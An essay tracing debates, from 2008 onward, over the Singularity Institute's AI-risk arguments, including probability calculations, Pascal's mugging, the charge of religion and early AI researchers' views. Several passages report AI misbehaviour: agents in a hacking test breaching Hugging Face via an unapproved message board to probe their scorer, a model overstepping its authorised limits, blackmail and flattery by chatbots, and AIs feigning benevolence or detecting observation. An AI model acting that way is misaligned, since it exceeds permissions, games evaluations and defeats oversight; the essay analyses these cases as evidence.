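Alexander Kruel, a German who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, objected mainly to the lack of evidence. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), he wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell whether it was anything more than consistent fiction. He called it a castle in the air and asked for the data behind the probabilities. Despite these criticisms, he said in the comments that he donated to the Institute.

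Kruel asked readers to imagine somebody who claims that a new particle collider has a 75% chance of destroying the world. He would want to know how the person arrived at the number and what independent experts thought of it. He would not be satisfied if the person said they had a lot of good arguments, or asked whether he had better data.

Yudkowsky, who was preparing for the Singularity Summit, wrote Kruel a long but hurried reply and asked other readers to find the links. He told Kruel to read his debate with Hanson and said that suspending judgement was not a realistic policy. He said a person who is unsure should express the doubt as a probability and act on that probability. On the lack of peer review, he said that scientists gain no prestige by checking very long arguments from people they have never heard of.

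Kruel still wanted a list of the main premises, with references and some way to calculate the risk. One commenter told him that he just wanted a brochure. His request was a reasonable one to make of an organisation that asked for money, and Muehlhauser admitted in his long reply to Karnofsky in July 2012 that the Institute's arguments were often vague. By then, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had partly supplied the list in *Intelligence Explosion*, which reviewed the evidence for and against three claims: that human-level AI before 2100 was a substantial possibility, that vastly superhuman AI might well follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value.

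Another commenter objected to the demand for experiments, asking who would be insane enough to experiment with destroying the world. Evidence also includes what we already know from physics about which machines are possible. Someone else listed things that machines had done. The chess program Rybka was rated 3265, against Kasparov's peak of 2851. An evolutionary algorithm had designed a circuit that worked even though some of its essential parts were not connected to anything. Entries in the Netflix contest had found patterns that no human could follow.

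These examples are good evidence that machines can exceed people at particular tasks, sometimes by methods people don't understand. As a third commenter pointed out, they are weak evidence about general intelligence. Machines were already far better than people at arithmetic in the 1950s, and researchers at the time drew the wrong conclusion from it. The examples also provide no evidence about what a superior machine would do to us.

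### Waiting to see

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, made the plainest version of the complaint about evidence after the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate became a free e-book. In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, on his blog Bet On It, he agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found the idea plausible at all. Caplan thought observation was a better guide to the world than imagination. He argued that clever adults do not get cleverer as they age, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. He described Yudkowsky's fallback as "This time it's different" and his own as "I'll believe it when I see it."

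Caplan was right about clever adults, but nobody can rewrite or copy their brains, which was the difference Yudkowsky had stressed. He was probably right about levelling off too, but the Institute's argument only needs the process to level off far above human ability. Waiting to see is a good rule when changing your mind late does little harm. Someone who refuses to believe in a new drug until the trial is over, for example, loses a few years of treatment. But what Caplan would need to see might come too late for him to act on it, and he did not name any earlier sign that would change his mind.

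Karnofsky's approach to a claim that nobody could test directly was to test the people making it. He thought that charities usually fail because they lack the feedback that success and failure give in other fields, and that the Institute had passed up chances to create some, such as trying to win impressive endorsements or to make inventions that people would pay for. Its published goals were either trivial, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences, but did not think they showed that their author was unusually rational, any more than enjoyable essays about basketball would show that their author could play.

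Muehlhauser replied that commercial inventions would distract the Institute from its mission, that it had never tried very hard to get endorsements, and that a forecast about the next thirty years cannot give quick feedback. These replies seem true and are good reasons for having no track record, but they did not give Karnofsky, who was being asked for money, the evidence a track record would have provided.

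### Six steps or three routes

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on far more specific assumptions than it appeared to. Specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory of Friendliness became useless. He had told Tallinn that some of the Institute's work was like designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. The distinction between intelligent and friendly might also disappear in practice. Watson's programmers, as he understood it, judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so a successful AGI might have something like friendliness built in. Karnofsky thought there was over a 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

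This kind of objection relies on multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps. Suppose there are six independent steps and a reader thinks each is 80% likely. The chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. At 60% each, it is 0.6⁶, or about 0.05. So a reader can think each step is more likely true than not and still reject the conclusion.

Yudkowsky had already answered in December 2008, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He pointed out that several routes can lead to the same outcome. A prosecutor prefers to give the jury one motive, even though "he did it for money, or out of jealousy, or for revenge" is more likely to be true than any one of the three. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff could also happen in several ways. Computers might start doing the research that improves computers. A small design change might greatly increase an AI's ability, just as a small change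 in brain design separates people from chimpanzees. Or an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times more hardware. He thought any of these might be enough alone.

If three independent routes each have a 0.26 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or about 0.60.

| Chance of each step | One route of six steps | At least one of three such routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
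| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The critics and Yudkowsky could each choose a calculation that suited them. Karnofsky admitted to Tallinn that one can rephrase any prediction as a long string of conditions. Kruel quoted the remark in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011) and added his own example. Mary will go to the supermarket if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine, so the trip sounds likely. But she will go only if she has money, and needs something, and the shop is open, so the same trip sounds doubtful.

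### Why dependence spoils both sums

Yudkowsky's three routes all fail if extra thinking power runs into steeply diminishing returns, just as Mary's three reasons for shopping all fail if the shop is shut. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that returns do not diminish steeply, and that each route then has an independent 0.65 chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 0.26 chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4 × (1 − 0.35³), or 0.38, instead of the 0.60 it would be if the routes were fully independent. Adding more routes could not raise it above 0.4.

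The critics' calculation errs in the opposite direction, giving too low a probability, when one step makes the next more likely. If the first step has a 0.8 chance, and each of the other five has a 0.95 chance once the steps before it are true, all six hold with a probability of 0.62. Multiplying is still correct, but each number has to be the chance of a step given the earlier ones, and a reader who considers the steps separately will usually supply the wrong numbers. If nothing is known about how the steps depend on one another, six steps with a 0.8 chance each could all hold with any probability from 0 to 0.8.

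The five premises that Kruel set out for a dangerous intelligence explosion in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* overlap. Rapid self-improvement had to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible, it had to be the default result of building an AGI, and people had to develop AGI quickly. He illustrated the economic premise with antimatter, which is physically possible to produce but impractical as a weapon, since half a gram would equal the Hiroshima bomb but take two billion years to make. However, anything economically feasible is also logically and physically possible, so the third premise already includes the first two. If each premise is given a 60% probability, multiplying all five gives 8%, while multiplying only the last three gives 22%.

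He then added four premises about the Institute: that it could solve the problem, would not make AI more dangerous, would not cause some worse outcome, and deserved support now. These belong in a separate calculation, because somebody can think AI very dangerous and the Institute a poor way to reduce the danger. Much of Karnofsky's third objection was about the usefulness of the Institute's theory rather than the danger.

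In 2012 Muehlhauser responded by defending a broader claim. He wrote that the case for the Institute did not require a hard takeoff, only that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what we like, that research can improve the odds, and that people should start on it now. This is much more likely to be true than the detailed story about one AI and a sudden explosion. But it is harder to test, because hardly any observation conflicts with the statement that machines won't necessarily do what we like. The Institute could answer the complaint that its argument had too many steps by dropping details, though this removed claims that critics might have checked.

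A single total can mislead even when the steps are independent. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread of estimates matters at least as much as the central estimate. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a true chance of 0.6 or of 1. The average is 0.8, so the average total is still 0.26. But the true total is below 0.26 in about two cases out of three, so we would probably be in a fairly safe world, with a 1 in 64 chance of being in one where disaster is certain.

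### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky also said that the argument needed less evidence than it seemed to. He described a man who put his chance of winning a new Australian lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. Telling this man that he will lose only corrects his mistake of giving one ticket as much weight as all the others together, though it sounds like a bold prediction. Yudkowsky called such a statement an "antiprediction". "Aliens will have no sense of humour" is another, because humour is a peculiarity of some minds on Earth and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

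He applied the idea to the speed of a takeoff. He wrote that an AI running on ordinary 2 GHz processors, if it takes off at all, will probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between is narrow. At two billion steps a second, 10¹⁵ steps take about six days and 10¹⁹ take about 160 years. So the takeoff will last less than a week or more than a century, and in the second case some faster AI will get there first. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument.

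When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that "less than a week or more than a century" may be an antiprediction, but choosing the week takes evidence. The premise is doubtful too. A range from a week to a century is narrow only if every timescale, from the shortest in physics to the age of the universe, starts out equally likely. If an AI depends on people to build its chips, or on experiments that take months, one would expect it to develop on human timescales. The man with the lottery ticket divided the possibilities badly, and Yudkowsky did not show that his own division was better.

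One reader of the original essay complained that everyone else kept arguing that other outcomes were possible, while Yudkowsky kept replying that foom was possible. Goertzel later made the same complaint. Hanson repeated that his figure was below 1%, and that even a 1% risk was serious.

### If there is even a chance

Some supporters told Karnofsky that even if the Institute's arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, the stakes were so large that a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger threatens to use magic powers to torture a billion people unless you give him your wallet. You are nearly sure he is lying, but he can always name a larger number, so if you simply multiply the harm by its probability, you will end up handing over the wallet.

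A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) showed what happens when a donor reasons like this. Suppose that 10⁵² future lives are at stake. If giving $1,000 to MIRI cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, the gift saves 10³⁵ lives on average. If it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves a ten-trillionth of one life. Nobody can tell which reduction is closer to the truth, so the calculation doesn't help the donor. It doesn't help a sceptic either, because each zero added to make the effect smaller is a further claim to know how little the donation does.

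Karnofsky had argued that a very shaky estimate should hardly change what we expect of a charity. For example, suppose charities in general do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and a rough calculation credits a new one with 1,000, give or take 1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty:

(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) / (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

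The donor should therefore expect about 1.001 units. The result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes a charity a thousand times better than average practically impossible from the start. People who think preventing extinction is that valuable would reject this assumption. Karnofsky thought his method ruled out charities whose only argument was the size of the stakes, but he did not claim it ruled out every charity that might be a thousand times better.

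The leading people at the Institute agreed with him about this. Karnofsky cited Michael Vassar and Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser replied that the Institute claimed the probability was not tiny. The dispute was then, rightly, about how likely the danger was and how much the Institute could do about it.

A small chance per donor does not by itself make an argument a mugging. If a $100 million research programme cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each $1,000 would cut it by one in ten million, and the programme would still be an excellent purchase. But Kruel pointed out that the size of the danger is not enough to justify the gift. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone and some other danger has a 10% chance. If money is less than a sixth as likely to solve the AI problem as the other one, the donor should give to work on the smaller danger.

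### What would count against it

The Institute's main claim would be refuted if somebody built a superintelligence without taking any care over its goals and people survived, but nobody would be alive to see the claim confirmed. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, a reader calling himself Unknown predicted that people would survive, and said he looked forward to hearing Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 at once and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Unknown sent the money to the Institute, and Yudkowsky confirmed the bet. They agreed that Unknown would win if people survived for about a week after the arrival of an AI clearly more intelligent than any human. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average only if his chance of having to pay is below 1%.

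A test that risks killing everyone is not much use, so the practical question is what the theory predicts about weaker systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, said in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025) that it predicts nothing. They were replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for a theory supported by evidence, which would have to make some predictions about existing systems, and did not ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

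The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, antisemitic outbursts by Grok, and flattery by ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares thought these fitted their theory that AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all very human, so the list is better evidence for human drives. But it is hard to think of a misdeed that people have never committed, so this rival theory is no easier to refute.

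Barnett and colleagues also used the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He could mean to poison everyone, and one could argue that most possible motives for sharing food are not generous, but nobody would believe it without specific evidence. Likewise, millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues thought the theory most naturally predicts that they would. But if the theory predicts this and it does not happen, then the theory is testable and the evidence counts against it, so they cannot also call it unfalsifiable.

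*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on LessWrong, answers that an AI may not try to escape or take over unless it knows that it can. The Institute had similarly warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak. This explains why good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety, though it is still some evidence.

Suppose you think the Institute's theory is 50% likely. If it is true, you expect a weak AI to do something alarming in a given test 30% of the time, and if it is false, 10% of the time. An alarming result should raise your confidence to 75% (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05)), and a clean result should lower it to about 44% (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45)). The alarming result changes your confidence more but happens less often, so the average change is zero. Someone who counts Claude's blackmail in favour of the theory must therefore count each uneventful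 test slightly against it, and there have been a great many of those.

Under a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to the idea that only empirical evidence counts. People can accept a proof without an experiment, but the book's argument rests on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans came to want other things, such as ice cream. Barnett and colleagues replied that natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They thought a better comparison was a child raised among people who all consider lending at interest immoral, since the child will very probably come to agree. Experiments on trained networks can help settle which comparison fits better.

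### The incidents of 2026

Barnett and colleagues also denied that people would get only one try at making AI safe. They expected a long middle period in which AIs would be like Microsoft, a company that nobody can easily switch off but that could not take over the world. People would notice and correct problems during this period.

Two incidents reported in 2026 look like they belong to the start of such a period. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. In September, Reuters reported,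 citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Proponents can claim considerable support from this. The agents had no grudge against Hugging Face but took an interest in it because it had something useful to them, and the Institute had always said that the danger was indifference. Omohundro had argued that a system with a harmless goal would take whatever helped it, and few goals are more harmless than doing well on a test. The agents' use of the message board also suggests that keeping AIs apart may not keep people safe.

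Critics can answer that the motive METR found is modest. An interest in the scorer looks like reward hacking, a habit that training can produce without any long-term plan, and is far from wanting the world's resources. The test also called for hacking, so the agents' choice of target was a worse surprise than their choice of method. And people found out within days, published what had happened, and later held back a model that failed its tests, roughly as Barnett and colleagues had predicted.

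Neither side should count the 700 agents as 700 observations. They ran in the same test and read each other's messages, so they are much closer to one observation. The breach is evidence for premise 3, that pursuing a goal leads a system to take things that belong to other people, and against the hope that this would happen only in theory. It is not evidence for premise 2, since no single system gained overwhelming power.

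OpenAI was able to step in during both incidents, so they favour the critics so far on premise 5, that people cannot correct mistakes afterwards. It could do so with GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its limits where the testers could see it. When a later model passes the same tests, OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned when it is being watched, and the test scores alone will not show which.

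## The charge that the argument was religion

To some critics, the Institute's argument looked like an old prophecy about the end of the world, retold by engineers. They were usually writing about the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the result. Kurzweil had made the idea famous, and he expected some people alive today to escape death by copying their minds into computers. The Institute had "Singularity" in its own name and in the name of its conference, so critics often took its warnings for part of Kurzweil's creed. Even if the comparison to religion fits Kurzweil's hope of living forever, it may not fit the Institute's fear that a machine will kill everybody.

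### The hope of living forever

IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the engineering magazine's special issue of June 2008, explained why people called the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". It accused believers of being fixated on avoiding death and found their timetable suspicious, since they expected the great advances to come just in time to save them. The magazine described the brain as a very odd computer and a conscious machine as a matter of time, but argued that a machine 400 years away would be no help to people obsessed with their own mortality. In the same issue, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, suggested that the idea of the Singularity was so bold that people set aside their disbelief.

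The point about the timetable is good, because people tend to believe what they want to be true. But it applies much less when forecasters predict their own death than when they predict their rescue.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, also wrote about death in *The First Church of Robotics* (2010), an essay for the *New York Times*. He thought computer scientists were as terrified by the human condition as anyone else and wanted an answer to it. His example was Silicon Valley's Singularity University, which he said preached that the internet would one day suddenly turn into a superintelligent AI. Lanier worried mainly about how such stories affect people now, since those who think of computers as persons may start to see human beings as computers too. *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, a later post on the blog The Frailest Thing, quotes his conclusion that this was "a new religion,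 expressed through an engineering culture", and adds that the historian David Noble had already traced the religion of technology much further back.

The most careful comparison came from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College. His book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life. His article of the same year, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, sets out the parallels with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and the saved will live forever in glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, the trouble is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Technology will soon free minds from it, and they will live on as software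 and may bring back the dead as simulations.

The religious themes Geraci found in these books were largely explicit. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote that people needed a new religion. Geraci thought this mattered whether or not the predictions came true, because popular books influence what governments and companies fund. He also pointed out that other cultures tell different stories about machines. In Japan, factories that introduced industrial robots often held Shinto rituals for them, and workers brought the robots flowers.

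Geraci's parallels are close for Kurzweil and Moravec. The Institute's argument fits them less well:

| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Kurzweil and Moravec | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit minds and then die | Somebody may build a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
| What changes it | God, soon | Technology, soon | The first superintelligence, at an unknown date |
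| Whether it ends well | Certainly | Certainly | Probably not, without years of preparation |
| What people become | Angelic beings | Software | The argument does not depend on it |

The third row matters most for the adversary framing. Moravec thought antisocial software would sell poorly and that manufacturers would soon stop making it. He disagreed with the Institute as much as any of its critics did about whether machines would turn out well by default.

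Some resemblance to religion remains. The Institute hoped that a Friendly AI would help with nearly every other danger to humanity, and it thought that a few people's work might decide everyone's fate. A critic could draw a religious parallel from these views without mentioning uploaded minds.

### Warnings of catastrophe

John Horgan, a science writer who contributed to the IEEE issue, interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 on the assumption that he was a disciple of Kurzweil. The interview went badly, Horgan recalled in his introduction to a later one, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In the later interview, he asked how the two men differed. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could work out from the growth of computing power when AI would arrive, that merging people with machines was an unlikely route to the first superhuman mind, and that "outcomes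 are not good by default". He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

He did share some of the hopes that Kurzweil's critics mocked. He told Horgan that he wanted to live a very long time, though he thought the laws of physics would probably rule out literal immortality. According to a LessWrong reader, he and Hanson had made peace after one of their disputes by jointly recommending cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

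The science-fiction writer Charles Stross addressed the Institute's subject more directly in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011). He wanted to correct readers of his novel *Accelerando* who had been writing to him as if he believed in what he called the rapture of the nerds. Hanson's response on Overcoming Bias, *Stross on Singularity*, quotes his opening remark that "Santa Claus doesn't exist". Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) gives his forecast that there would be no takeoff, hard or slow, and that people would live among "increasingly solicitous machines".

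Stross based this on an argument about engineering. He expected people to build AIs that treat their users' needs as their own and have no sense of self to compete with them. He thought such an AI might harm its owner by accident, but would be no more likely to turn on him than a person is to shoot himself in the head, and no more likely to make itself smarter than a hand is to grow a motorcycle.

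He concedes more in his first comparison than he seems to, because the disaster the Institute feared was also an accident. His second comparison assumes that an AI would have to want to improve itself. AI companies have since begun asking their models to help build the next ones, so a model can work on better AI simply because its users tell it to.

Another charge of religion was aimed at predictions of catastrophe. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the Singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and started from a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Vinge had written that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The human era had not ended by 2023, although people can argue about whether the means existed by then. Prophecies usually fail by missing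 a date. Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody could know whether AI was near or far, so his position could not fail in that way, but his critics also had no easy way to check it.

### Belief without proof

The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord tried to make the charge precise. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) distinguished three views of the support needed for belief in something momentous and invisible, such as God. Rationalists want a deductive proof, or at least a very evident argument. Empiricists want direct perception of the thing. Fideists think people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord found neither rationalist nor empiricist support for the claim that the Singularity will come within about a century. They concluded that believers were fideists, whom nobody should take seriously in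 science or engineering.

Their demand for direct perception is too strict for any forecast. Astronomers don't rely on faith to predict an eclipse in 2050, though nobody can see it yet. So the charge depends on whether the believers have good arguments. In the full version of 2012, with Paul Bello as a third contributor, they attacked the premise that machines will match people. They supposed that human minds can perform computations that no ordinary computer can. Nothing in mathematics rules this out, and if it is true, machines running on ordinary computers can never catch up.

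Human-level AI is not certain, but an uncertain claim can still have considerable evidence behind it. Michael Anissimov, defending the believers, answered that decades of brain research had given no reason to think that minds have special powers. Vinge replied that pure proof is not much use outside mathematics. People who plan for an uncertain future consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming.

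Bringsjord and Bringsjord did cite evidence against the Singularity, writing that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in natural language. Language models now converse far better than toddlers do, so the same test now counts in favor of the Singularity. It does not establish that machines will surpass people at everything, or that they will be dangerous, but anyone who accepted the test as evidence in 2011 should accept it now.

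### A long record of failure

The comparison with religion is a more serious argument when it rests on the record of past predictions. People have often predicted the end of the world, or its rescue, and been wrong. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci asked what reason there is to believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He also noted that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike earlier prophets, could point to actual achievements in technology.

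Early in 2010 a LessWrong member who wrote as taw directed this argument at the site's own readers. He put belief in the Singularity into the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. He gave the same rate to belief in nearly omnipotent beings. He said readers could accept a very low probability, find a better class, or explain why the method failed in this case.

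Experiments support this method, often called the outside view. Psychologists asked one group of people to plan their Christmas shopping in detail, and on average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only for a date, expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days early but finished one day early. When researchers asked about their past essays, the students said they usually finished one day early. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had relied on that record instead of their plans.

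Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that the students' next essay resembles their earlier ones about as much as those resemble each other. He compared it to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Nobody has a barrel of self-improving AIs. Anyone who wants a past record must therefore pick some other kind of event, and he thought the choice decides the answer:

- taw picked prophecies of a new world, which suggests that nothing will happen.
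- Hanson picked his past jumps in growth, which suggests that the economy will speed up again.
- Yudkowsky, if he had to play, would pick the start of life and the start of human design, which suggests that anybody who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish.

He called this "reference class tennis" and said he would rather reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent far more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed over which abstractions to trust. He suggested looking at how well others had done when reasoning with terms such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky suggested listing the events without their labels and asking how much they show about AI. He thought the invention of farming would then look like weak evidence.

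The same dispute had arisen years earlier on a futurist mailing list, in a thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One contributor proposed collecting every prediction of an unprecedented event and counting how many came true. Another replied that a reference class has to be obvious, and that making one up doesn't produce an outside view. The count would still have been worth doing. It would have included flight and the moon landing as well as the Second Coming, but no one seems to have done it.

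LessWrong readers answered taw with the examples of flying machines, the transmutation of elements and the industrial revolution, all of which had looked absurd or unprecedented beforehand. One reader replied that the inventions of the last century had left the world's long-run economic growth at about 3% a year, so even unprecedented events may change less than people expect. He also mentioned the 1890s fear of running out of coal and the food scares of the 1960s. Those forecasts are a more damaging comparison for the Institute than the prophet Daniel, because educated people made them from data and worked through the details.

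### Two classes compared

An invented example shows how far the choice of reference class can move an estimate. Suppose a historian lists 200 failed prophecies of a transformed or ruined world. She also lists 20 general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and judges that 18 of them transformed ordinary life, though none of the 20 killed everybody.

A record of no successes does not prove that success is impossible, so she uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n cases, it puts the chance of success next time at

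(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The prophecies give a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5%, for any great change, and she uses the same figure for extinction. The technologies give 19/22, or about 86%, for a transformation and 1/22, or about 4.5%, for extinction. If she is unsure which list AI belongs on, she can average the two estimates for each outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that AI belongs with the technologies.

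| Chance that AI belongs with the technologies | Chance that it transforms life | Chance that it kills everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 43% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 86% | 4.5% |

Even a 10% doubt that AI belongs on the first list makes a transformation about eighteen times as likely. So taw's figure of almost zero is justified only if we are nearly certain that AI is a prophecy and not an invention. That was debatable in 2010, and hardly anyone could believe it now that hundreds of millions of people use the technology.

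The last column changes much less. Classing AI as an invention makes it likely to change the world, but no invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the class gives no particular reason to expect that AI will. The 4.5% figure is also mostly a result of the short list. With 1,000 harmless technologies, Laplace's rule would give about 0.1%. Even if proponents show that AI belongs among the inventions, their case for catastrophe still depends on premises about goals and control, which need separate evidence.

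The record also has a flaw, as one of taw's readers pointed out, because nobody would be here to count a prediction of human extinction that had come true. Survivors will always find that every such prediction failed, whether they live in a safe world or have been lucky in a dangerous one. This weakens the record as evidence but does not make it worthless. In a very dangerous world, one would also expect many disasters that killed a large part of humanity and left survivors to record them, and inventions have caused few on that scale.

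### What a resemblance can show

After his 2011 essay, Stross wrote another that traced Singularity beliefs to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. In *Charlie Stross: Federov’s Rapture*, a LessWrong thread about the second essay, readers suspected Stross of arguing from guilt by association. One pointed out that Pythagoras was a vegetarian and asked whether all geometers must therefore be vegetarians. An idea's origins can explain why it appeals to people, but the idea may still be true.

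Yudkowsky gave Horgan much the same answer. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from problems such as war and climate change. Yudkowsky told him that he was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether an AI's improvements to itself would lead to bigger ones depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people would be escapists whatever those facts were. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet. Someone who refuses to believe in them because the belief is childish will be wrong if there are any, so he should look.

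This is right about the machines, but most people cannot examine the algorithms and must decide partly by how much they trust those who issue the warning. Evidence that a group is drawn to prophecies is relevant to them. Suppose you put the chance of a danger at 10% before a group warns you about it, and you think the group would warn of a real danger 80% of the time and of an imaginary one 20% of the time. The warning should raise your estimate to about 31% (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). If you learn that its members love stories about the end of the world, and decide that they would warn of an imaginary danger 70% of the time, the same warning should raise your estimate only to about 11% (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.63)).

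The charge of religion can justify giving the group's word almost no weight, but it cannot justify lowering the estimate below the 10% you started with. You would need some evidence about AI to go lower. The charge also doesn't affect the group's arguments, which you can check without trusting anyone.

Such distrust had some grounds. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, found that communities devoted to perfecting human reason returned to religious tropes and narratives even though they were openly atheist and derided religion. One commenter had likened work such as Goertzel's to the Holocaust, language more typical of talk about heresy than about software. On the other hand, the Institute's members did things that sects seldom do. They argued in public for years with opponents such as Hanson and kept the record online, and Muehlhauser conceded that they had not published a clear formal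 argument.

Critics still make the charge, and many aim it at the hopes for AI. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology will mend a broken world, prolong the life of the body and free the mind from matter, and cites Geraci on Moravec and Kurzweil. That fairly describes much of the advertising for AI. Proponents of the warnings can agree with all of it, because the people who most fear superintelligence have always said that this dream will not come true by default. Proponents can also repeat Yudkowsky's advice to look in the closet, which is easier to follow now than in 2010, when neither side could examine a system with anything like general ability.

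## What working AI researchers and scientists said, 2009 to 2014

AI researchers were better placed than most people to judge the Institute's warnings, and many of them publicly gave their opinions about superintelligence between 2009 and 2014. These opinions were usually reassuring, but the researchers generally did not explain their reasons well.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to study the long-term effects of AI on society. AAAI wanted the panel to consider, among other things, the prospect that computers would match or surpass human abilities. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret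 Boden.

The members divided into three groups and talked by email and phone for several months. Nineteen of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they liked the symbolism but that the two situations were very different. The biologists had recently learned to alter genes, had halted some of their research, and needed to act urgently, while AI researchers called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

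One group considered the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it. Its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They wanted AI researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

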